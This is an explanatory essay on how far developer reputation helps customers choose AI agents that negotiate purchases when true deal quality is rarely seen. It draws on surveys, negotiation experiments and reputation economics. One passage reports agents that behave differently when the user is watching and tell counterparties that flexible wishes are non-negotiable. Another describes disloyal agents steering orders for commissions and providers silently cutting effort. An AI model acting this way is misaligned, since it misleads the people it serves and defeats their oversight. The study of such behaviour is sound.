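# Developer reputation as a guide to choosing AI agents when deal outcomes are rarely observed

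## Choosing an AI agent to make deals for you

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Some agents now make deals by searching for products, comparing offers, bargaining with sellers and paying. An agent's provider is the company that develops the agent, or the model inside it, and puts its name on it. People choosing an agent often have little to go on except the provider's reputation. How useful that reputation is depends on what customers can learn about the agent's deals, and usually they learn little beyond the price.

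Using AI agents to make deals is still new. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, thought that personal shopping agents might arrive within five years. The ICO's *AI'll get that!* (2026) lists buying, watching for sales, finding finance and negotiating prices among their likely tasks. Two months later the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition and consumer regulator, observed in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most consumer AI still helped people with decisions but left them to do the coordinating, monitoring and acting themselves. The same paper describes a hypothetical future case, summarised by the law firm Ashurst, in which a personal agent tracks prices, negotiates offers, switches suppliers and completes purchases. By 30 October the CMA and three other British regulators had issued a joint statement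 on how existing law applies to such agents.

### One purchase and the four parties to it

A small bakery might buy 5,000 cake boxes every three months. The owner used to call suppliers herself, but now she gives an agent the box size, a delivery date and a ceiling of $2,500. The agent contacts suppliers, bargains and pays $2,100, and the boxes arrive on time and fit. The owner doesn't see that a different agent, or the same agent after two more rounds of bargaining, would have paid $1,900. That missed deal is the counterfactual deal. The bakery loses the $200 difference, but the invoice doesn't show it.

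The bakery is the customer (economists say "principal"), the person or firm the agent makes the deal for. The agent is the AI system that searches and bargains, and the provider is the company behind it. The box supplier is the counterparty, the other party to the deal, and it keeps the $200 that the bakery failed to save. A supplier may use an agent too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a small market called Project Deal in which agents bought and sold on behalf of its staff.

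### Loyalty and competence

An agent can fall short of the counterfactual deal because it lacks competence or because it lacks loyalty. Competence is how good a deal the agent can get when it tries. Loyalty is whether it pursues the customer's interest and not the provider's or a seller's. An agent that gives up after the supplier's first concession lacks competence. An agent that steers the order to a supplier who pays the provider a commission lacks loyalty, and greater skill only makes it better at serving the wrong party. The bakery's owner cannot tell from the price whether the agent lacked competence, lacked loyalty, or got an excellent result at $2,100 in a week when cardboard was expensive.

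In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 63% were highly concerned that AI in finance would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than the customer, and 62% were highly concerned about mistakes that would cost them money.

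Economists distinguish the problems a customer faces before and after she hires an agent. The first is adverse selection, in which the agents on offer differ in traits she cannot see. Suppose half of them would save a bakery $600 a year and half would save $200. If the owner cannot tell which is which, she will pay no more than the average, $400. A provider whose better agent costs $450 a year to run would lose money at that price and leaves the market, while a provider whose weak agent costs $100 to run makes a profit. Customers then find only weak agents, and the most they should pay drops to $200. George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

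After she hires a provider, the owner faces moral hazard, which is the provider's temptation to save effort or cheat when nobody sees what it does. The provider decides how much computing to use on each negotiation. Ten rounds of bargaining cost it more than three, and the customer can't see how many it ran. A provider can also start taking money from sellers after its customers have settled in. So even if the owner knew that a provider could build an excellent agent, she would still not know whether it was running that agent at full strength on her boxes.

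### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

In most markets, buyers cope well with hidden quality because it does not stay hidden for long. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) separated search qualities, which buyers can check before buying, from experience qualities, which they discover only through use. The dimensions of a cake box are a search quality, since the buyer can read them in the catalogue, while its ability to hold up under a wet sponge cake is an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge in normal use even after the purchase. Its example was the removal of an appendix, where the patient recovers either way and does not find out whether the organ was diseased. A credence good is a service dominated by such a quality. Car repair is the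 standard commercial case, because a driver whose car now runs cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

According to Darby and Karni, the judgement is possible but takes extra money or work. The patient could pay for a pathologist's report. The bakery's owner could telephone five suppliers herself, but then she would have done the work she hired the agent to do.

A negotiating agent has qualities of all these kinds. The subscription fee is visible in advance. Gross errors show up quickly. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it did, for $30,000 that he could not afford. In an ordinary purchase, though, the most important quality is how close the price came to the best one available, and in that respect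 an agent is close to a credence good. This is in one way harder to judge than a car repair. A second mechanic can inspect the old part, but a negotiated price has to be compared with a deal that nobody made, and only the supplier knows the lowest price it would have accepted.

Customers do learn the true quality of some deals. The owner may meet another baker who paid $1,900 for the same boxes in the same week. The share of deals whose true quality becomes known to customers is the observation rate, written *q*. It is zero for a pure credence good and near one for a chair or a sandwich. Some shoppers try to raise it by checking the AI's information themselves. The marketing company Zeta polled 2,000 Americans who shop with AI, and according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, more than half worried that the AI might leave out options better suited to them, and 94% cross-checked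 its information at least sometimes.

### Two meanings of reputation

A provider's good reputation can mean one of two things, and each helps with a different part of the customer's problem.

Reputation can be a belief about a provider's type, meaning a fixed hidden trait such as honesty or ability. The owner might think a provider is 70% likely to build capable agents, then lower that figure after a friend's bad experience or raise it after a good result in an independent test. This kind of reputation helps with adverse selection because it gives her a reason to choose one agent over another before she has used either, even if the provider doesn't care about its image.

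Reputation can also restrain a provider of any type, because customers who would leave after bad service are worth money to the company as long as it treats them well. This remedy for moral hazard works only if future business is worth more to the provider than what it could gain by cheating now. The value of that business can be large. Scripps News reported a survey by the lender Synchrony and the research firm Oxford Economics in which three-quarters of consumers expected to shop less with a brand, or drop it, if its AI assistant recommended a poor product. People overstate such intentions in surveys, and the question assumed that the customer would notice the problem. That assumption is reasonable for a poor product but much less so for a box order that cost $200 too much.

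Both kinds of reputation require customers to see outcomes. Those outcomes must then be remembered by the customers or their friends, or kept in a public record. They must also be tied to a lasting name, so that the company responsible later bears the blame or gets the credit. Finally, customers must act on what they know, by leaving a bad provider or paying more for a good one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the four probabilities combine. Suppose owners discover one bad deal in twenty, so *q* is 0.05. They still remember it when the subscription comes up for renewal four times in five, blame the right provider nine times in ten, and then switch one time in four. The chance that the provider loses a customer over a bad deal is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.009. Even if owners always remembered, blamed the right provider and switched, the chance would be only 0.05, because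 they can't react to bad deals they don't discover. If customers talk to each other, however, a provider can lose many sales from a single discovery.

The public seems ready to hold providers responsible for their AI agents. In a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 65% of the 885 Americans who had an opinion said the company behind an agent should answer for a fraudulent transaction the agent completes, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. But victims eventually see fraud on a bank statement, whereas people rarely learn whether an agent got them a good deal.

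### How many people let agents buy

Few people have let AI make purchases for them. Official and academic-style surveys have so far measured the steps that lead up to this. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of 5,119 American adults used AI chatbots and that 42% of all adults used them to search for information. Its published questions did not cover letting AI buy things. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents.

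The FCA survey comes nearer. Yonder described to each respondent a financial service in three versions, each with more autonomy than the last, and asked whether they would use it:

| What the AI does | Would use it, all consumers | Would use it, current AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the customer acts | 36% | 48% |
| Acts, but asks permission each time | 30% | 40% |
| Acts alone within goals set in advance | 20% | 28% |

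The task also mattered. For the version that acts alone, 24% would have let it manage their insurance and 16% would have let it move money between their accounts. These answers are about imagined financial services, where the stakes are higher than in most shopping.

Actual behaviour was more cautious. Of those who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help, and only 9% of that group had given it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the AI's advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% followed its suggestion. Comparing matters for reputation because it shows customers some of the other deals they could have made. They stop seeing those deals once the agent completes the purchase alone.

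For ordinary shopping, the figures vary widely and come from companies with something to sell. The consultancy Accenture surveyed 4,048 American consumers in August and September 2026 and found that 73% were open to working with a shopping agent, 22% would let AI decide what to buy and 8% would let it buy independently, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*. A YouGov report on the Black Friday sales found that 4% would let AI buy without asking, according to Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving*. In a YouGov poll of British adults for the payment company GoCardless, 13% said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next twelve months, according to GoCardless' *Black Friday*.

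At the other end, the advertising agency Croud announced that 69% of Americans were open to AI purchases without approving each one. Its press release gave neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since Croud counted anyone who would let AI buy *something*. The trade publication PYMNTS has published both a figure of 6% for consumers who would let an agent make a purchase on its own and, in *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy*, 24% for those who would let one "shop and buy for them". People are also more willing to let AI buy routine goods. In a poll by the shopping-rewards company Wildfire, which Coupons in the News covered alongside YouGov's, more than one in five were happy for AI to buy groceries or household items without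 being asked.

Judging by these surveys, probably fewer than one in ten consumers would now let an agent make purchases of all kinds freely, and perhaps a fifth would do so for a narrow task within limits. The surveys covered only consumers, so a firm like the bakery, for which buying is a chore and a cost, may be quicker to delegate.

Respondents to the FCA survey also chose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their money. The most common choice was clear rules on protection (32%), followed by a proven record of accuracy and reliability (30%). Only 13% chose an offer from a financial company they already trusted.

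## What a finished deal tells the customer

When the agent has bought the boxes, the bakery's owner knows that the deal closed, what it cost and how long it took. If she reads the messages, she also knows whether the agent was friendly or firm. She can't see what deal she could have had instead, so this information helps her judge the agent only if it differs between good and bad agents. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 recorded both what a customer would see and how good the deals were, and the two were often only weakly related.

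### Closing, speed and tone

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had AI agents bargain over supply contracts 9,840 times. The seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, and the two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Because the researchers set the costs and the demand themselves, they could calculate the largest joint profit available and see how much of it each deal achieved. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, sorted into three tiers by ability. These are the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself:

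| Model tier | Ended in a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible joint profit | One side accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Even the weakest models nearly always reached a deal, but in about one negotiation in five they accepted a contract that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such offers. They were also the fastest, so an owner who chooses an agent because it is quick and always reaches a deal may pick the worst one. But speed doesn't prove that an agent is bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Liang and Xu put in the weakest tier, needed only 2.45 rounds and still achieved 98.7% of the possible profit.

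Joint profit also doesn't measure how the buyer and seller split it. In these negotiations, the buyer received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. On a joint profit of $1,000, those shares would give the buyer $400 with OpenAI's models and $700 with Alibaba's, though the buyer would see a closed deal either way.

A friendly tone can be misleading too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all built on the same OpenAI model. The agents bargained about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left the other side with a better impression. In the tenancy and job negotiations they also did better overall, because their talks broke down less often. But when they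 reached a deal, they claimed less of its value than colder agents. A customer who reads a pleasant exchange that ends in agreement can't tell whether a colder agent would have got her better terms.

She might try watching the agent at work. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents in seven bargaining games with and without the user present. With the user there, agents made an average of 5.0 offers rather than 2.9 and conceded in smaller steps. They also presented the user's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% when the user was absent. In one case, the user had said that a target was not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. This toughness was only weakly related to the payout. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the payout had a correlation of 0.18 with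 smaller concessions and 0.08 with hardened demands, compared with 0.39 for the opening offer. An owner who watches one negotiation therefore sees a more stubborn agent than the one that works when she is away, and she can infer little about the price from its stubbornness.

How much people like a kind of help is not a good guide either. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In each game, they could use one of three kinds of AI help, all based on the same model. One advised them, one commented on their own proposals and one bargained for them. Although 44% preferred the adviser and only 19% the agent that bargained for them, the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to that agent. The evidence that individuals gained by delegating was weaker.

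### Project Deal

Researchers invented the goods or their values in these experiments, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used things that people owned and wanted to sell. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered for a week-long market and received $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with the employees.

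Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People met afterwards to exchange the goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, and they learned which one it was only after a final survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The four markets together produced 782 deals.

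The table compares the two models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that each model sold in one market | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
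| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher | 0.378 |

A gap of about $2.50 is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

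The participants rated how fair each deal was from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Star ratings based on answers like these would be about the same for both models.

Some mistakes were easy to see. When people met to swap their goods, one participant found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. That agent ran on Opus, the stronger model, as did every agent in the real market. Owners of Haiku agents paid a few dollars too much but had no such visible sign of the mistake.

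Anthropic found that telling an agent to be aggressive didn't help much. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, one line of the instructions gave each agent a number for how patient it should be, and differences in that number explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the profit. If instructions can matter that much, a customer who gets a good price can't be sure whether it came from the provider's model or her own instructions.

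Anthropic's market of 69 volunteers gives fairly solid evidence that, in that market, a gap in bargaining skill between two models affected the prices of ordinary goods. Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same people and items across runs. But it notes that it could not randomise which deals took place, so the figures might overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. Similarly, in the earlier simulations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers and sellers with weaker agents lost money to those with stronger ones.

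The pilot is much weaker evidence about how large the gap would be elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and they were trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues. The pilot also compared two models from one provider, and Liang and Xu found that ranking models by ability can fail to predict results across providers. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models. Both of Anthropic's models were called Claude, so a participant who relied on Anthropic's reputation would have had no reason to ask for one over the other.

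### Whether the participants noticed

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed the participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four and asked them to rank the results. An ordinary customer sees only one outcome. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey, and all 61 reached this question. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one of the two mixed markets and a Haiku agent in the other. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher, and 11 their Haiku result.

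Seventeen of 28 is 61%, which looks like a modest preference for Opus, but chance could easily produce it. If each person had tossed a coin, 17 or more would have chosen Opus about 17% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in favour of Haiku raises this to 34.5%, the p-value Anthropic reports. For a preference for Opus to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose it.

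People may still be able to tell the difference. With only 28 participants, the true share who prefer the Opus result could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. If it were 61%, a study of that size would find a significant preference only about one time in six, and Anthropic would have needed about 170 people for an 80% chance of finding one. The satisfaction scores are also imprecise. The difference of 0.217 (p = 0.378) is compatible with a true advantage for Opus of as much as 0.7 points on the seven-point scale.

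Anthropic writes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A safer reading is that any awareness was too faint for a survey of this size to detect, even though people could compare all four results. They were comparing more than price, because the agents had bought and sold different things in each market. Someone might reasonably prefer the market where he got the books he wanted, even if he overpaid.

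### What ten good deals teach

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the owner can learn from deals that merely look successful. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result with a good agent ÷ chance of the result with a bad agent)

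Suppose the owner is 60% confident that she has a good agent, which gives odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Suppose also that a deal looks successful whenever it closes below her ceiling, and that good agents manage this in 90% of deals and bad agents in 80%. Each apparent success then multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Ten in a row multiply them by about 3.25, to 4.87, which makes her about 83% confident. There is still about a one-in-six chance that the agent is bad.

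She would learn more from a failure. Bad agents fail twice as often as good ones in this example, so one failure halves her odds that the agent is good and cancels the effect of almost six successes.

If the ceiling is generous, good and bad agents will both nearly always stay under it. Suppose good agents look successful in 95% of deals and bad agents in 94%. Each success then multiplies her odds that the agent is good by only 1.011, and ten in a row raise her belief from 60% to about 62.5%. She would need about 111 successes in a row to reach 83%, and even a good agent would produce a run that long only about three times in a thousand. A single failure is also weak evidence, lowering her belief from 60% to only about 56%.

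The percentages are invented, but Liang and Xu's figures suggest that the second case is more realistic. If the customer counts each closed deal as a success, ten closed deals would raise her belief that her model is in the strongest tier rather than the weakest from 60% to about 67.5%. If the alternative is the middle tier, they would raise it to 60.2%.

A customer can learn as much from seeing the true quality of one deal as from a long run of apparent successes. Suppose good agents come within 5% of the best available price in 80% of deals and bad agents in 30%. If the owner learns from another baker that her price was within 5% of the best, her belief that the agent is good rises from 60% to 80%, almost as far as ten apparent successes took her in the first example. But at the observation rate of 0.05 assumed earlier, she sees a deal's true quality only once in twenty deals on average.

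### How many deals expose a $2.50 gap

The owner could also ignore whether deals look successful and compare prices. She could use one agent for some purchases and a second agent for others, and see which pays less on average. This comparison is difficult because prices also depend on the goods, the week, and whether the seller is in a hurry.

Suppose one agent pays $2.50 less per purchase, close to the gap in Project Deal, and that prices vary around their average with a standard deviation of $15, a figure assumed for this example. The owner wants a test that wrongly declares the second agent better only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real $2.50 gap 90% of the time. On the normal curve, these requirements correspond to the values 1.645 and 1.282. The number of purchases she needs from each agent is:

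2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (15 ÷ 2.50)² ≈ 617

That makes 1,234 purchases, 617 for each agent. The 186 deals in Project Deal's real market each had a buyer and a seller, so the average participant took part in about 5.4 deals in a week devoted to trading. At that pace, 1,234 deals would take more than four years. A bakery that makes 100 purchases a year would need about twelve years, and the comparison would work only if neither agent changed in that time. The worse agent would also have cost the owner about $1,540 more than the better one over its half of the purchases.

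The number of purchases she needs depends heavily on how much prices vary. If prices varied by $7.50 instead of $15, she would need about 155 purchases from each agent, a quarter as many. The best way to reduce this noise is to compare prices for the same item, which is why paired test purchases need far fewer deals. Anthropic could detect a gap of about $2.50 with 782 deals because the same goods were on sale in all four markets, so price differences between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, didn't affect the comparison. Even when Vaccaro and colleagues gave every agent the same scenarios, they typically needed 100 to 200 negotiations per agent to identify the winner reliably, which is too many for a single customer.

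### Estate agents who sell their own homes

Researchers studying human agents have rarely been able to see the counterfactual deal. Estate agents are one exception, because they sometimes sell their own homes. An agent keeps all of any increase in the price when she sells her own home, whereas most of it goes to the client when she sells for someone else. If she gets better results for herself with the same skills, the difference is an estimate of what clients lose because her interests differ from theirs.

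In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that homes owned by estate agents sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for the features recorded in their data. This fits the agents' incentives. On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who keeps, say, 1.5% of the sale price would earn only about $167 more by holding out for it, and would have to spend another week and a half showing the house. She therefore gains by persuading a client to accept an early offer, but would lose by accepting one on her own home. Such an agent is competent enough to get the higher price but not loyal enough to get it for her client.

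Clients could hardly notice this. They see a house sold quickly for close to the asking price, and most will not sell another for years.

The comparison works only if the agents' own homes are otherwise like their clients', and that is disputed. An agent's house may have a renovated kitchen or a better view that a database of floor areas and bedroom counts leaves out. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, found the usual premium of 3% to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it faded when they accounted for the written descriptions in the listings. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the earlier estimates left out differences between the homes. If so, agents may have served their clients about as well as they served themselves,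 and the 3.7% isn't a settled measure of disloyalty.

Even economists with thousands of sales to compare can disagree about whether agents cost their clients 3% to 4% of the price, and a client with one sale has far less to go on. Researchers can compare AI agents more cleanly by giving the same item to two different agents in parallel copies of a market. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a folding bike had the same worn tyres and faulty latch whether Opus or Haiku was selling it.

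## When the fear of losing customers keeps a provider honest

A bakery owner who rarely learns what her agent missed may still get good service, because the provider can't know which failures she will discover. If the provider would lose years of her business over one discovered failure, it has a reason to make the effort on every purchase. Economists have worked out how large that loss must be to keep a provider honest, and how the threat weakens when customers discover fewer failures.

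### Profit that a cheat would lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court enforces them and its managers don't value honesty for its own sake. A firm that cheats gains once, by selling a cheap product at the price of a good one, and then loses its customers. But if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, those customers were bringing in no profit, so the firm will cheat even if every customer hears about it at once. Customers who understand this won't pay for quality, so no firm supplies it.

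The fear of losing customers keeps a provider honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the extra profit on future sales, discounted to today's value, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to protection money. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality products must sell above cost, and that the premium repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation.

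An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, sets the premium equal to the interest rate between purchases multiplied by what the firm would save by supplying the worst quality it can get away with. If good service costs $2 more than bad service and the interest rate is 2.5%, a premium of five cents is enough. If customers notice the true quality only some of the time, the firm needs a premium equal to that amount divided by the probability that they notice. The premium rises to $1 if they notice one time in twenty and to $5 if they notice one time in a hundred.

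### The condition step by step

An agent can bargain properly and still get a bad deal, or accept the first offer and get a good one. The model in Cabral's *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (2007) allows for this kind of luck. Suppose the provider charges the bakery π per purchase, and proper bargaining costs the provider ε in computing. The deal goes well with probability α if the provider makes this effort and with the lower probability β if it doesn't. The bakery pays before it knows how the deal went.

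Cabral's customers see every failure. For an AI agent, suppose instead that customers learn of only a share *q* of failures, and that they leave for good after the first one they learn of. Trust then ends only if a deal fails and the customer finds out. The chance that it survives a purchase is:

ρ = 1 − q(1 − α) with effort

ρ' = 1 − q(1 − β) without effort

Let *V* be what the bakery's trust is worth to an honest provider, counting this purchase and all later ones. The provider earns π − ε now. With probability ρ it still has the bakery's trust at the next purchase, when that trust is again worth *V*. It multiplies later profit by its discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. So:

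V = (π − ε) + δρV, which gives V = (π − ε) ÷ (1 − δρ)

If the provider skips the effort once, it saves ε. But the chance that it keeps the bakery falls from ρ to ρ', and this costs it δ(ρ − ρ')V on average. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

δ(ρ − ρ')V ≥ ε

One lapse is all we need to check. A provider that keeps the customer faces the same choice again at the next purchase, so if a single lapse doesn't pay, a series of them doesn't either. Substituting the formula for *V* and solving for δ gives:

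δ ≥ ξ ÷ ((ρ − ρ') + ρξ), where ξ = ε ÷ (π − ε)

Here ξ is the saving from cheating as a fraction of the honest profit margin. The larger it is, the more a provider must care about the future to stay honest. A wider gap between ρ and ρ' lets a less patient provider stay honest, because cheating then reduces its chance of keeping the customer by more.

Suppose the fee is $10, proper bargaining costs $2, and deals go well 95% of the time with that effort and 60% without it. Then ξ is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If the bakery discovers every failure, skipping the effort raises the chance of losing it from 5% to 40%. For a provider with a δ of 0.9, the bakery's trust is worth about $55, so skipping the effort saves $2 but loses about $17 on average. If the bakery discovers only one failure in twenty, skipping the effort raises the chance of losing it from 0.25% to 2%. The bakery's trust is now worth more,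 about $78, because an honest provider seldom loses a customer through bad luck. But skipping the effort loses only $1.23 on average, less than the $2 it saves, so the provider cheats.

| Share of failures discovered (q) | Trust survives with effort | Trust survives without effort | Least δ at a $10 fee | Lowest honest fee at δ = 0.976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.43 | $2.42 |
| 0.05 | 99.75% | 98% | 0.94 | $5.04 |
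| 0.01 | 99.95% | 99.6% | 0.987 | $16.07 |

δ is 0.976 for a provider that discounts future profit by 10% a year and whose customer buys every three months. At a $10 fee, this provider stays honest if customers discover at least about 1.8% of failures, or one in 56, so it would be honest if they discovered one in twenty but would cheat if they discovered one in a hundred.

Even a provider that meets the condition may give bad service. If customers expect bad service and won't pay for anything better, the provider has no profit to protect and no reason to improve. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, notes that this outcome can persist too.

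Some customers also stay after discovering a failure. With the earlier guesses about how often owners discover a failure, remember it, blame the right provider and switch, only 0.9% of failures cause the provider to lose the customer. The lowest δ that keeps a provider honest then rises to 0.988, and the provider in the example cheats.

A provider's choice of model also depends on what customers count as a failure. Suppose a provider could save the same $2 by replacing one of the strongest models with a middle-tier one. Middle-tier models closed almost as many deals in Liang and Xu's negotiations, so if the bakery leaves only when no deal closes, the least δ is 0.996 and the provider in the example would make the switch. It wouldn't switch to a model from the weakest tier, because those failed to close deals so often that the least δ drops to 0.89. The fear of losing customers who judge by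 closed deals would keep a provider from using the worst models but do little to stop it from using a mediocre one.

### Frequent purchases and customers who talk

Profit from the next purchase is worth more to the provider if it comes soon. With the same 10% annual discount rate and $10 fee, a monthly buyer has to discover only 0.6% of failures to keep the provider honest, while a customer who buys once a year has to discover 7.4%. The threat of losing a customer therefore protects firms that buy often better than a family that uses an agent once to find a house. The threat is weaker if customers may leave for other reasons. If the bakery has a 5% chance each quarter of closing down or changing software anyway, it has to discover 5.8% of failures instead of 1.8%.

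A provider that is about to leave the market has little to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows which period is a firm's last, no premium can keep it honest in that period. Customers will then refuse to pay extra in the last period, which removes the firm's reason to behave well in the one before, and so on back to the start. The premium can still deter cheating if customers know that the firm will close someday but not when.

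A new name has a similar effect. In Cabral's 2005 primer, a seller that can create names for free cheats under one, drops it and starts again under another. Buyers can prevent this by trusting only sellers that have first spent a large enough sum, for example on advertising, because a cheat would have to spend it again under each new name. An established provider would find it hard to drop its name, but a small company that sells someone else's model under its own name might do so cheaply.

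A provider's size matters only under certain conditions. A large provider has more customers to lose, but it can also cheat more of them. In the basic theory, where customers discover all bad service, these two effects cancel out. Klerman (2018), in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, shows that they don't cancel when customers discover only some of it. If each bad deal has a 1% chance of coming to light, a firm that cheats on one deal per period has a 1% chance of exposure, but a firm that cheats on 100 has a 63% chance. With the same $2 cost of effort and the same quarterly discounting, Klerman's formula gives these prices:

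| Deals per quarter | Chance that someone discovers the cheating | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $6.82 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $2.50 |
| 100 | 63% | $2.08 |

A large firm can therefore charge less than a small one and still have a reason to be honest. Klerman assumes that everyone hears about a single bad deal and stops buying, and that honest firms never make a bad deal by accident. If customers never talk to each other, the large firm loses its advantage, because a provider with a million customers then has the same reason to be honest with each of them as a provider with only one.

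How much sharing helps depends on the group's size and how forgiving it is. Suppose each customer discovers only one failure in a hundred. On its own, the bakery could keep a provider honest only if the provider's δ was at least 0.987. If ten bakeries share what they learn and all leave after any discovered failure, the minimum δ falls to 0.88. Under that rule, the provider is most tempted to cheat all ten at once, because it can lose the group only once.

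A group of 1,000 can't use such a strict rule, because even an honest provider would have a 39% chance each quarter of losing them all through bad luck. If the group leaves only when it discovers three or more failures in a quarter, an honest provider loses it in about 1.4% of quarters, while one that cheats everyone loses it in about 76%. Under this rule, the provider may be tempted to cheat only one or two customers at a time, but a δ of about 0.49 is enough to prevent that.

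Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive on recommendation. But a longer public record doesn't always keep a seller honest. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studied customers who see only how often a seller recently made an effort. With a longer record, more customers see each lapse, but a single lapse looks less alarming among many good results, so customers may keep buying and the seller can get away with occasional shirking.

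### What a higher fee buys

The provider can also become more trustworthy by charging more. To keep it honest, the fee must be at least $5.04 if the bakery discovers 5% of failures, and at least $16.07 if it discovers only 1%. The additional $11 pays for no extra computing or bargaining and serves only to give the provider more to lose. If the bakery discovers only 1% of failures and the agent's help is worth only $12 per purchase, the bakery won't pay a fee high enough to keep the provider honest.

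Customers can't easily tell whether a fee is high enough to keep a provider honest because, as Klerman observes, they would need to know the firm's costs and how often bad service comes to light. But they can see some of what the firm has at stake. Klein and Leffler argue that high premiums attract new firms, which compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers stop trusting the firm, such as signs, logos and advertising. This spending serves as collateral, and customers can infer from heavy advertising that the firm expects to earn the money back from future sales.

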